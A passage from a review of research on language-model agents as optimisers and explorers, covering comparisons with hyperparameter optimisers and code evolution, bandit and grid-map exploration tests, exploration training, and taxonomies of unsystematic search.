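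### Autoresearch against standard optimisers

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested language models against standard optimisers, a comparison that both sides of the dispute lacked. They wrote a script to extract 14 settings from Karpathy's training file, including the model's depth, batch sizes and several learning rates, and chose a permitted range for each by hand. They then used nine methods to search for the settings with the best score. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, in five-minute trials, and ran three times with different seeds. The 24 hours excluded the time language models took to produce their proposals.

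Four of the methods used no language model:

- Random search draws each setting at random from its range, whatever the earlier results were.
- TPE (tree-structured Parzen estimator) divides past trials into a good group and the rest. It then tries values that are common in the good group and rare in the other.
- CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws its trials from a bell-shaped cloud around a central guess. It moves the cloud towards the trials that did well and stretches it in the directions that brought improvement.
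- SMAC uses a collection of decision trees to predict the scores of untested settings from past trials.

TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC are close to pure cases of feedback-driven search, since they have no training data to imitate. Four other methods relied on a language model. One agent saw the history of trials and proposed new values for the 14 settings. Another, Karpathy's original agent, could edit the code freely. The other two were versions of LLAMBO, which has a language model predict how well candidate settings will score. The ninth method, Centaur, combined CMA-ES with a language model.

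The table gives each method's best score averaged over three runs, the standard deviation between runs, and the share of trials that crashed because they ran out of memory. Every method started from Karpathy's default settings, which scored about 0.991. The main experiments used the 27-billion and 0.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5.

| Method | Language model | Best score (lower is better) | Memory crashes |
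|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9766 ± 0.0008 | 13% |
| Centaur | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9767 ± 0.0013 | 20% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Free code editing | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | none | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
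| Free code editing | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
| Free code editing | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | none | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, later version | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |
| Free code editing | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.9910 ± 0.0001 | 19% |

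Within the fixed set of 14 settings, all three standard optimisers beat every method that relied on a language model alone. The agent limited to those settings hardly improved on the defaults and did worse than random search, although it could see its earlier trials. It made small changes near its starting point and found little there, so its problem was not excessive randomness. With each numerical setting on a scale from 0 to 1, its successive trials were 0.057 apart on average, compared with 1.382 for random search.

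Letting the agent edit the code freely narrowed the gap. With Qwen3.5-27B, the agent clearly beat random search, though standard optimisers found equally good settings about four times as fast. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent scored 0.9770. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that even this model fell short of the best standard method, but its average was only 0.0002 behind TPE's, and TPE's runs varied by much more than that. With three runs each, the result is better described as a tie. The tasks also differed, because the agent could change anything in the file, while TPE could change only the 14 settings.

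Ferreira and colleagues suggest that small and medium-sized models have trouble keeping track of the state of a search. Their main evidence is that both versions of LLAMBO ran out of memory about as often as random search, whereas TPE and CMA-ES learned to avoid the settings that caused crashes. This evidence is weaker than it looks because, according to the paper's appendix, the later version of LLAMBO hides failed trials from the model when it makes predictions. The agent limited to 14 settings crashed in only 1 per cent of trials, apparently mainly because it stayed near the safe defaults.

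The experimenters also turned off Qwen3.5's thinking mode, which may have made it worse at using past trials. The nine methods didn't include a version of the same agent with its history withheld, so the study shows how well the agents searched but not how much they learned from their trials.

### Why the hybrid did best

In Centaur, CMA-ES proposes settings for every trial. On 30 per cent of trials, the language model receives the proposal, the five best results so far, the last 20 trials, and the centre, size and shape of the distribution CMA-ES samples from. It can then accept or replace the proposal. Qwen3.5-27B replaced it every time, and the 0.8-billion-parameter version did so 95 per cent of the time. CMA-ES updates its distribution from each result, even when the language model chose the settings.

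In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and long-range attention in every layer. The language model changed the batch size to 64, a power of two, which suits the way GPUs process data. It also switched every layer to short-range attention, which uses less memory. The trial set a new best score for that run. CMA-ES could have found such a combination only by trial and error, because it has no information about GPUs or attention.

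Yet the language model's proposals succeeded less often than those of CMA-ES. In the same run, 6 of the model's 88 trials set a new best score (about 7 per cent), compared with 18 of CMA-ES's 187 (about 10 per cent). The model may have helped indirectly, because CMA-ES also learned from the model's trials. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the model's knowledge kept unlucky runs from drifting. Adding Qwen3.5-27B to CMA-ES reduced the standard deviation between runs from 0.0036 to 0.0005.

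Giving the language model more control eventually made the results worse. When Qwen3.5-27B took 80 per cent of the trials, the score was 0.9902, worse than random search, though this comes from only two runs. Results with the 0.8-billion-parameter model were best when it took 10 per cent of the trials, the smallest share tested.

Centaur worked about as well with the tiny Qwen model as with the one more than thirty times larger, so CMA-ES may benefit from any occasional disturbance, informed or not. Replacing some of CMA-ES's proposals with random ones would test this, but none of the nine methods did so. But Centaur scored better with Claude Opus 4.6, which is evidence that the quality of the proposals matters, at least for a stronger model.

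If so, Centaur succeeded because the language model supplied knowledge from its training while CMA-ES did most of the learning from results. The hybrid in the CRISPR experiments divided the work similarly. But Ferreira and colleagues tested only one task, and the best mix of language model and CMA-ES could easily differ on another.

### Did the agents search architectures or adjust numbers?

A much larger set of experiments seems more favourable to agents. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analysed 10,469 experiments in which agents running Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed systems to recognise collisions in dashcam videos. Over 27 days, the agents chose among pretrained networks that convert video frames into numbers (backbones), networks that combine those numbers over time (encoders), and many training settings. The discrete choices alone allowed 108,000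 combinations.

Li separated architecture from tuning with an analysis of variance. He put experiments with the same backbone and encoder in one group, and calculated what share of the variation in scores lay between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_g n_g(\bar{y}_g-\bar{y})^2}{\sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}.$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of experiment $i$, $\bar{y}$ is the overall average, and $\bar{y}_g$ is the average of the $n_g$ experiments in group $g$. A value of 1 would mean that only architecture affected the score. Li found a value of 0.94 across 838 experiments and concluded that the agents were doing genuine architecture search.

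The 94 per cent figure depends heavily on how many experiments fell into each group. When Li took ten experiments from each group, architecture explained 50 per cent of the variation. Most of architecture's effect came from using one backbone, V-JEPA 2, which had been trained on video instead of still images. Among experiments with that backbone, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5 per cent of the variation.

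A more basic problem with the inference is that the analysis measures how much architecture affects the score, which is a fact about the task, so a random search could produce the same percentage. Architecture also explained 75 per cent of the variation in Li's second dataset, which Li takes as further support for architecture discovery by agents, but the 31 experiments in that dataset came from random search.

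Li compared the agents directly with random search by training 172 systems with configurations drawn uniformly from the whole space. After 50 experiments, the best random configuration had an average precision of 0.9648, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.9852 for the agents. After 100 experiments, random search had reached 0.9751, while the agents remained at 0.9852.

But the agents had a head start. Li counted their experiments only after people had fixed the last software bug, so that bugs would not affect the comparison. By then the agents had already run more than 7,000 experiments and settled on V-JEPA 2, while random search started with no earlier results. The best random configurations also used V-JEPA 2, so the winning backbone was not hard to find by chance, though the agents had spent their first ten days on image-only backbones. The scores are also hard to interpret, because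 every score in this comparison is higher than 0.9245, which Li gives as the best result of the entire campaign.

Li also shuffled the order of the agents' own experiments, and the shuffled sequence reached high scores sooner than the original. This isn't evidence against the agents, because an agent that learns makes its best proposals late, and shuffling moves some of them earlier.

For much of the campaign, bugs made the software ignore the agents' choices of loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) and of how to pool information across frames. In principle, an agent could have discovered this by checking whether changing those settings ever affected the results, but people had to find the bugs. Together with an error in the data splits, the bugs affected about 8,975 experiments.

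The agents proposed architectures as well as numbers. They suggested combining three backbones, which was outside the original search space, and the best version ranked tenth. This supports Li's claim more directly than the analysis of variance does. Li's contact email includes the name of Orze, the system that ran the experiments, which suggests a connection. An independent replication would therefore be particularly useful.

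### Evolving programs with a language model

Some systems search for whole programs by a process modelled on evolution. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, is the best known, and ShinkaEvolve, from Sakana AI, is a similar open-source system. They start with a program and have a language model write variations of it. Software runs and scores each variation, then chooses some programs as parents for the next round, usually favouring both high scores and variety. In one problem, the program must place 26 circles in a unit square without overlap, making the sum of their radii as large as possible.

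*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested whether the evolutionary machinery was necessary by comparing ShinkaEvolve with simpler methods. The simplest baseline sampled programs independently from Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept the best. A sequential baseline generated a batch of programs, then put a random selection of those that had run without error into the prompt for the next batch, without favouring better scores. ShinkaEvolve used models from the same Gemini family. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper.

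*Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported that the sequential baseline matched AlphaEvolve on four of the nine problems and matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on seven. The 2026 paper also gives four for AlphaEvolve, but six for ShinkaEvolve. Independent sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve on two problems and ShinkaEvolve on four.

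Both baselines draw every program from a trained model prompted with the problem, so neither is blind search. The result shows that elaborate selection added little to what the model already produced.

The sequential baseline beat independent sampling on four of the problems, lost on two and tied on three, so including earlier programs in the prompt helped modestly. On the circle problem it reached 2.63590, compared with 2.63598 for ShinkaEvolve and 2.632 for independent sampling. One clear exception to the general pattern was the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central one in 11 dimensions, where AlphaEvolve's answer of 593 was far better than the baselines' 438 or ShinkaEvolve's 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, so the reason for its lead is hard to determine. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, so small differences from its results may be due to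 chance.

How people set up a problem before the search affected the results more than how the software searched. For one inequality, every method improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers reformulated the problem so that the programs could search a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482 on the same budget. Expert advice in the prompt also helped. With it, ShinkaEvolve found the best known circle packing in all three runs, compared with one of three when the advice was minimal.

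Feedback seemed more useful in machine-learning competitions, where each method had 24 hours per task. The sequential baseline showed the model its earlier programs without picking out the best ones. It matched or beat AIDE, a program-search system designed for such competitions, on six of ten tasks, while independent sampling did so on only two.

Gideoni and colleagues also found a larger version of the problem with Karpathy's random seed. They used several methods to design scaffolds, which are arrangements of model calls, for solving competition mathematics. The selected scaffolds were more than ten percentage points less accurate on the test questions than on the validation questions. A simple majority vote over repeated answers, which involved no search, did better on the test. The validation set was small and the answers varied from run to run, so the searches had largely selected scaffolds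 that scored well by luck. Retesting the most promising scaffolds on more questions led to better choices.

### What distinguishes a good optimiser

These comparisons don't show why some language models improve programs more reliably than others. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including finding short routes through 30 or 60 cities, improving prompts, fitting equations to data and writing rules for packing items into bins. Each model ran twice on each task, producing ten candidates in each of 30 generations, for a total of 72,000 candidates across all models and tasks.

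Models that gave better answers without the loop generally finished with better results, but models with almost the same initial ability could finish with very different results. On the 60-city problem, Gemini 1.5 Pro gradually concentrated on one group of similar routes and kept improving them. Mistral-7B started at a similar level but kept producing routes that were very different from one another, and it improved little. Across the study, the novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final result. Novel candidates were more likely to set a new best score only when the other candidates in that generation were fairly similar to one another.

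The best predictor of final results was how often a model improved on the best solution so far, but this is partly circular because a run with many improvements will tend to finish with a high score. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured how often each candidate beat the parent solutions the model had seen. Initial ability and the size of the model's changes explained 20 per cent of the variation in final results within tasks, and adding the rate of improvement over parents raised this to 37 per cent. Once that rate was included, large changes no longer had a separate negative effect, which suggests that they did harm mainly because they were less likely to be improvements.

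This helps explain why one agent did worse than random search in the autoresearch experiments. It also made small changes, which are useful only if the model can judge which ones to make, and its changes rarely improved the score.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced some of a good refiner's candidates with those of a poor refiner whose initial ability was similar. On the 60-city problem and the bin-packing rules, results got steadily worse as the poor refiner's share grew. The effect on prompts was weaker and less consistent. The researchers acknowledge that the two models may have differed in other ways, but the experiment makes it unlikely that the good results came from random variation plus selection by the software, because the choice of model would then have mattered much less.

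This does not show that the models were learning during the run. The software kept the scores and chose the parents, so a model could do well by making sensible improvements to whatever it was given. The study also covers models from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer ones may search differently.

### A large speed-up without a random-search control

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tests how much a model can speed up training code. It reports that its models made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. No one appears to have published a random-search control for this task. Random edits would be a weak control, because nearly all of them would break the code.

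Two more informative comparisons would be to give the same model an equal number of independent attempts without its earlier timings, and to let a standard optimiser tune the numbers in the code. The present figures show that newer models are much better at the task, but this could come from having learned more ways to speed up code, making better use of the timings, or both.

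## Do agents seek information on purpose?

An agent can use feedback without seeking it out. The autoresearch agent limited to 14 settings, for example, saw all its results but rarely tested values far from its starting point. In directed exploration, an agent chooses an action because its outcome is uncertain and would be informative, sometimes passing up the option that looks best. Random exploration can lead to the same choice, but it doesn't take into account how informative each option is. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary work, so researchers use small artificial tasks in which they control how much the agent knows about each option.

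### A choice between two options

The standard task is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The agent tries to earn as much as it can but sees only the payout of the option it picks. It therefore has to balance exploiting the option that looks best so far against exploring others that might turn out better.

Suppose option A has paid out on 12 of 20 tries and option B on 2 of 4. A greedy rule picks the highest average so far, which is A's (0.6 against 0.5). The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule adds a bonus that is larger for options with fewer tries. In a common version, an option with average payout $\bar r$ after $n$ tries, out of $t$ tries in total, gets the score

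$$\bar r + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}}.$$

A scores 0.6 + 0.56 = 1.16 and B scores 0.5 + 1.26 = 1.76, so UCB picks B. If B kept giving a reward half the time, its bonus would shrink, and UCB would return to A after about eleven more tries.

The ε-greedy rule explores at random instead. With ε at 10 per cent, it picks any option at random on a tenth of its turns and follows the greedy rule on the rest, so it picks B 5 per cent of the time. It would pick B just as often if B had paid out on 200 of 400 tries, even though there would be little left to learn about it. An experimenter can therefore tell the two kinds of exploration apart by changing how often the agent has tried an option while keeping its average payout the same.

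### The Horizon Task

Wilson and colleagues used this idea in the Horizon Task, published in 2014, to study exploration in people. A player chooses between two slot machines in games of 5 or 10 trials. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, leaving one free choice in a short game and six in a long one. According to *Differential Effects of Psychotic Illness on Directed and Random Exploration*, one machine gives an average of 40 or 60 points, the other's average is 4 to 30 points higher or lower, and rewards vary around each average with a standard deviation of 8 points.

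Suppose the left machine gave 55 points on its only trial and the right one has averaged 58 over three. The estimate for the left machine has a standard error of 8 points, compared with 4.6 for the right, so the left could easily be the better one. A player with one choice left should still take the right machine, because they won't have another chance to use what they learn about the left one. With six choices left, trying the left machine may earn more points overall.

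*A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random* defines directed exploration as how much more often players pick the less familiar machine in long games than in short ones. To measure random exploration, the experimenter shows players two payouts from each machine, so that neither choice is more informative, and counts how much more often they pick the machine with the lower average payout in long games than in short ones. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* points out that the comparison with short games matters because some people like or dislike unknown options, and some are careless.

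People explore both deliberately, to gain information, and at random. In pooled data from 1,392 participants in *Random Exploration is Random* (2026), both kinds of exploration changed with the length of the game. Random exploration can also work well. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* notes that adding the right amount of noise to the options' values can come close to the best possible results.

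*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) applied the Horizon Task to Llama models and Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments (unrelated to the optimiser of the same name). It measured how well the models predicted human choices and how often they picked the better slot machine in simulated games. These measures suit a study of imitation, but they do not show whether a model seeks information. A model could reproduce people's exploration because it has learned what people do, and the share of good choices does not show which kind of exploration led to them.

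A broader test uses a game in which players combine known elements to create new ones. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) compares people and models in this game and concludes that the models think too quickly to explore well. It also considers another motive for exploring, empowerment, which favours results that open up more possibilities. But the most detailed evidence on why models fail to explore comes from ordinary bandit tasks.

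### Knowing what to try and not trying it

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 bandit problems described in text. In the main task, one of five buttons paid out 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. They tried up to 32 prompt designs, and only one combination of model and prompt explored reliably.

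In 5 out of 10 runs with the most basic prompt, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the second half of the run. The greedy rule failed in this way in 48 per cent of runs and UCB in 2 per cent. When the experimenters asked GPT-4 for a probability for each button and used those probabilities to pick one at random, it no longer abandoned the best button, but it kept pressing all five about equally often.

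GPT-4 succeeded when the prompt hinted that it should explore, asked for written reasoning, and replaced the raw list of results with a summary giving the number of presses and average payout for each button. Over 40 longer runs, it abandoned the best button in 3 per cent with the summary and 12 per cent with the raw list. The summary added no information, so part of GPT-4's difficulty was keeping track of the results. The experimenters had turned off random sampling of the model's text, so that randomness did not cause its switching between buttons. The models date from 2023, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

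Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the causes in three sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Given ten buttons, 50 turns and written reasoning, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried 65 per cent of the buttons on average, and the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40 per cent. The models hardly tried any new buttons after the first ten turns. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about a quarter.

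The experimenters then asked the largest model to write out the UCB rule, calculate each button's score and act on the result. Its calculations identified the right button 87 per cent of the time. But the paper reports that, after correct calculations, the model chose that button in only 21 per cent of cases and made a greedy choice in 58 per cent (64 per cent in the paper's introduction). A greedy choice here means pressing the highest-scoring button among those already tried when the calculations favoured an untried one.

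This gap between knowing and doing is another reason to be cautious about an agent's written reasoning. The same model came close to UCB's results when the harness tried every button once at the start, so the model could use information about the options but often failed to collect it.

Schmied and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the two smaller models on their own reasoning, rewarding choices that scored well, and both models then scored higher. The share of buttons that the smallest model tried rose by about 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised that share from 50 to 70 per cent. The researchers conclude that this training also narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured that gap in the largest model, not in the smaller ones they trained. The evidence that training increased exploration is therefore stronger than the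 evidence that it made models act on their own reasoning.

Copying UCB worked even better. When the experimenters trained the smallest model on recorded choices made by UCB, it performed about as well as UCB itself. An agent can therefore explore in a directed way by imitating a procedure, as with the halving method in the lock example.

### Counting moves that no strategy would justify

An agent may do badly in a bandit task because it did not look for good options or because it did not use the ones it found. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) measures these two failures separately in grid tasks. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies individual moves.

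The agent moves one cell at a time on a map it cannot see in full. In each cell, it learns which directions are open and whether the cell contains a task. The agent completes a task by visiting its cell, but some tasks have prerequisites. If it arrives before meeting them, it has to come back later. One task is the goal, which the agent must complete within a move limit of three times the number of open cells on the map. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so a model can't use general knowledge to guess where they are or which comes next.

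A task is ready when the agent knows the task's location and has met its prerequisites but has not yet completed it. What the agent should do depends on which tasks are ready and whether it knows of open cells it has not visited.

| Situation | Cells worth heading for | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No task is ready | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
| The goal is ready | The goal's cell | Exploitation error |
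| Only other tasks are ready, and no unvisited cells remain | The cells of those tasks | Exploitation error |
| Only other tasks are ready, and unvisited cells remain | Both kinds | Both errors |

A move that enters an unvisited cell or completes a ready task is progress and never counts as an error. A move that brings the agent closer to none of the cells worth heading for is always an error. With only one such cell, every move towards it is correct. With several, an agent could wander back and forth for ever and always be getting closer to one of them. To catch this, Park and colleagues calculate a "stale score" from the path since the last progress:

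$$S = c + e + n.$$

Here $c$ is the number of independent closed loops in the path. The term $e$ is the number of times the agent has crossed between each pair of neighbouring cells so far, beyond the first two crossings, summed over all pairs. The term $n$ is the same sum for visits to each cell. A move is an error if it raises $S$. Two crossings are allowed because, in graph theory, the best methods of exploring an unknown network cross each connection at most twice.

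An agent in a corridor of five cells starts in cell 4, walks to cell 3 and then to cell 2, and finds no tasks. Cells 1 and 5 are open and unvisited, so it should head for one of them, but it keeps turning back just before it reaches either end.

| Move | Cell | Loops $c$ | Extra crossings $e$ | Extra visits $n$ | Stale score $S$ | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
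| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

On move 5, the agent crosses between cells 2 and 3 and enters cell 3, each for the third time. On move 6, it crosses between cells 3 and 4 for the third time. Both moves are exploration errors because no task is ready. Entering cell 5 next would count as progress and reset the counts to zero. The first four moves also achieved nothing, but the score allows one ordinary trip there and back. This avoids treating a difference in strategy as a mistake, but it means the score understates wasted effort.

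### What 13 models did on the maps

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including one with open weights. In a linear fit, the logarithm of the exploration error explained nearly all the variation in success between models ($R^2$ = 0.947), while the exploitation error explained almost none ($R^2$ = 0.006). The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed every map.

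The strong relationship is partly built into the task, as Park and colleagues recognise, because an agent cannot complete a goal it has not found. An agent that finds few tasks also has few chances to make exploitation errors, so a low exploitation error is weak evidence of skill. The comparison shows that the weaker models often failed at a basic part of the search, while the best ones could explore an unfamiliar map without familiar meanings to guide them. Because of these dependencies, it does not show that exploration matters more than exploitation in general.

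The two best models also explored differently. In the second half of a run, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to go straight to its destination through cells it had already seen, even when an equally short route passed through new ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept visiting new cells along the way. Both succeeded every time, so you couldn't tell from their success rates that Gemini was collecting more information.

Instructions and record-keeping made a large difference to weaker models. Of the four prompts tested on GPT-4.1, the one telling it to prioritise unvisited cells produced the lowest exploration error and the highest success rate. In another experiment, the harness added a list of visited cells, unvisited open cells and ready tasks to each observation. Each row below covers 27 runs.

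| Model and harness | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, basic | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with summary | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4.1, basic | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1, with summary | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |

As in the earlier bandit study, the agent could have worked out everything in the summary from its own history. Much of its seemingly aimless wandering apparently came from failing to keep track of the map. But the summary also drew attention to the unvisited cells at every turn, which may have encouraged exploration as well as helping the agent remember. A summary that listed only visited cells would help separate the two effects.

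### Paying for information early

Exploring Park's maps takes only moves. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) tests agents that can also use energy to get information. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only the 5 × 5 block of cells around it, sometimes with errors. It can use energy for a scan, which widens its view for one step, or for a measurement, which reveals hidden cells nearby. It can also interact with special tiles whose rules it doesn't know and which may produce a key, a hazard or nothing.

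GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did most of their scanning and measuring in the first few steps, then mainly moved. This makes sense because, as in the Horizon Task, information is worth more when an agent has more choices left to use it on. But it is weaker evidence of directed exploration than the Horizon Task provides, because nobody varied the length of the game. An agent with a fixed habit of looking around first would show the same pattern.

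A better sign is that GPT-5 mini measured more often as the proportion of hidden cells rose, up to an average of 2.6 times per run. Its behaviour depended on how much there was to find out, though each condition had only five runs. In the main experiment, GPT-5 mini also gathered the most information of these four models and took the fewest steps when it succeeded. But gathering more information did not consistently lead to more success. GPT-5 mini succeeded less often than GPT-5.2 on the smallest grid (34 per cent against 48) and slightly more often on the largest (30 per cent against 26).

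Qwen3-235B, by contrast, spent many of its early steps and most of its energy interacting with tiles, and hardly scanned or measured. It won 2 per cent of games on the smallest grid and none on the larger ones. This behaviour is close to blind trial and error, but Qwen3 ran without its thinking mode, while the other models used theirs where they had one. The difference may therefore be due more to reasoning before acting than to the models themselves.

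### Training agents to explore first

Most reinforcement learning for agents rewards finishing the task, whether or not the agent learns anything about its surroundings. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects exploration. They placed agents in three text environments (AlfWorld, ScienceWorld and the crafting game TextCraft) without a task and told them to find out as much as possible in up to 100 steps. They then measured what share of a list of important places, objects and possible actions each agent had discovered.

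Average coverage was 89.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, 49.3 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 28.5 per cent for the small open model Qwen3-4B. Reinforcement learning on tasks reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage to 18.8 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B's from 22.2 to 12.6 per cent. After this training, Qwen2.5-7B stopped after 7 to 12 steps on average. Some of the fall in coverage may reflect confusion about being given no task, rather than an inability to explore when a task requires it.

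Ye and colleagues then alternated the usual task runs with exploration runs, which rewarded coverage, at a ratio of five to one. They tested each trained agent both when it started the task immediately and when it first explored and wrote a summary to use later. The table gives average success across the three environments.

| Model | Training | Task at once | Explore first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% |
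| Qwen2.5-7B | Tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Exploring first helped only the agents that had trained for it. These agents had extra interaction with the environment before the task began, so the last column does not compare methods given equal amounts of interaction. But training on exploration also improved results when the agent started the task immediately. In failed runs, this training reduced repeated actions from 63.4 to 24.9 per cent and raised recovery from errors from zero to 20.1 per cent.

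Poor exploration could make an agent less successful. Qwen3-4B carried out tasks using notes from other models' exploration. Notes from Claude Opus 4.5 raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while those from the small open models lowered it. Even notes from an agent trained to explore made results worse when that agent had only ten steps to explore. An agent that knows only a little about its surroundings may follow misleading notes when it would have done better to rely on what it already knew.

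Schmied and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased exploration, while Ye and colleagues found that it reduced exploration. The rewards may explain the difference. In a new bandit problem, an agent has to try the buttons to discover which one gives rewards, so exploring helps it earn them. In a household game with familiar rules, an agent can often succeed by repeating a routine that worked in training. Reinforcement learning may therefore encourage exploration only where it leads to rewards, though the two studies differ in too many other ways to establish this.

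### From small tasks to real ones

Small artificial tasks can show whether an agent explores when its general knowledge helps little. They can also show whether an agent fails because it doesn't look for information, doesn't remember what it found, or doesn't act on a correct conclusion. These causes are hard to tell apart in a coding task, where nobody knows in advance what each experiment would reveal.

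Tests that use meaningless names don't measure how well an agent explores when it recognises its surroundings. Park and colleagues gave the tasks on some of their maps meaningful names, such as "Pasta" and "Tomato Pasta", without changing their structure. GPT-4.1's success rose from 3 of 20 runs to 9, and its exploration error fell. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 5 of 20 runs with either set of names, but with the meaningful ones it made more exploration errors and fewer exploitation errors, apparently because the familiar words led it to rely too much on what it had already found.

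Knowledge matters even more when there are too many options to try. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) includes a question-answering task in which a model suggests a few candidate answers for further testing. Candidates chosen at random earned an average reward below 0.1, far less than the model's suggestions. Good suggestions come from the model's prior and don't require directed exploration, because the model doesn't have to identify which candidate would be most informative.

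The remedies may not carry over to larger tasks either. A harness can easily list five buttons or the open cells of a small map, but it can't list every possible change to a program. Krishnamurthy and colleagues make a similar point about bandits with many options, where a table of averages summarises very little if the agent tries each option only once or twice. The games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents must work out unfamiliar rules, come closer to this difficulty because the agent has to decide what to record before it knows what matters.

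## Why do agents repeat themselves and miss options?

An agent with a clear goal can still search badly. *EVGeoQA* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for places on a map, describes an agent that needed a charging station meeting two conditions. It spent four steps near the user's position and found nothing suitable. Although its prompt contained no rules for exploring, it then moved on to more distant areas, choosing points that let it search new parts of the map. Yet it overlooked a suitable station closer to where it had started.

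This search was neither blind nor systematic. A systematic search makes only legal moves, covers the necessary options and doesn't repeat any needlessly. Park and colleagues' score for wasted moves on grid maps partly measures how systematic a search is. A disorderly search is easy to mistake for a random one, so it helps to know the different kinds of disorder.

### Three conditions for a systematic search

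Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, wander among possible solutions. They describe a problem as a set of states, with a starting state, one or more goals and rules for moving between states. A search is systematic if it meets three conditions:

- Validity: every step follows the rules.
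- Effectiveness: the search reaches at least one goal.
- Necessity: every state it visits helps to reach a goal or to rule out a dead end.

The second condition depends on success as well as orderliness. An agent that checked options in perfect order but ran out of time just before reaching the right one would still count as a wanderer. We therefore learn more from the specific errors an agent makes than from the label.

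To find these errors, Lu and colleagues chose eight tasks with known procedures: counting a symbol in a string, finding the largest number in a sliding window, counting islands on a grid, counting the edits that separate two strings, clustering points, factorising numbers, listing the permutations of a list with repeated items, and the Game of 24. The models could not use code and had to record their steps in a fixed notation, so that software could compare the steps with a correct record.

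| Type of failure | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Boundary violation | Counting characters beyond the end of a string |
| Invalid exploration | Procedure omission | Stopping before the last window of numbers |
| Invalid exploration | Incorrect backtracking | Returning to the wrong branch while listing permutations |
| Unnecessary exploration | State revisitation | Trying 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 again after getting 19 |
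| Unnecessary exploration | Infinite self-loop | Alternating between two failed ideas until the budget runs out |
| Evaluation error | State staleness | Using a point that already belongs to another cluster |
| Evaluation error | Execution error | Dividing a large number incorrectly |
| Evaluation error | Unfaithful conclusion | Reporting only a few of the attempts made |

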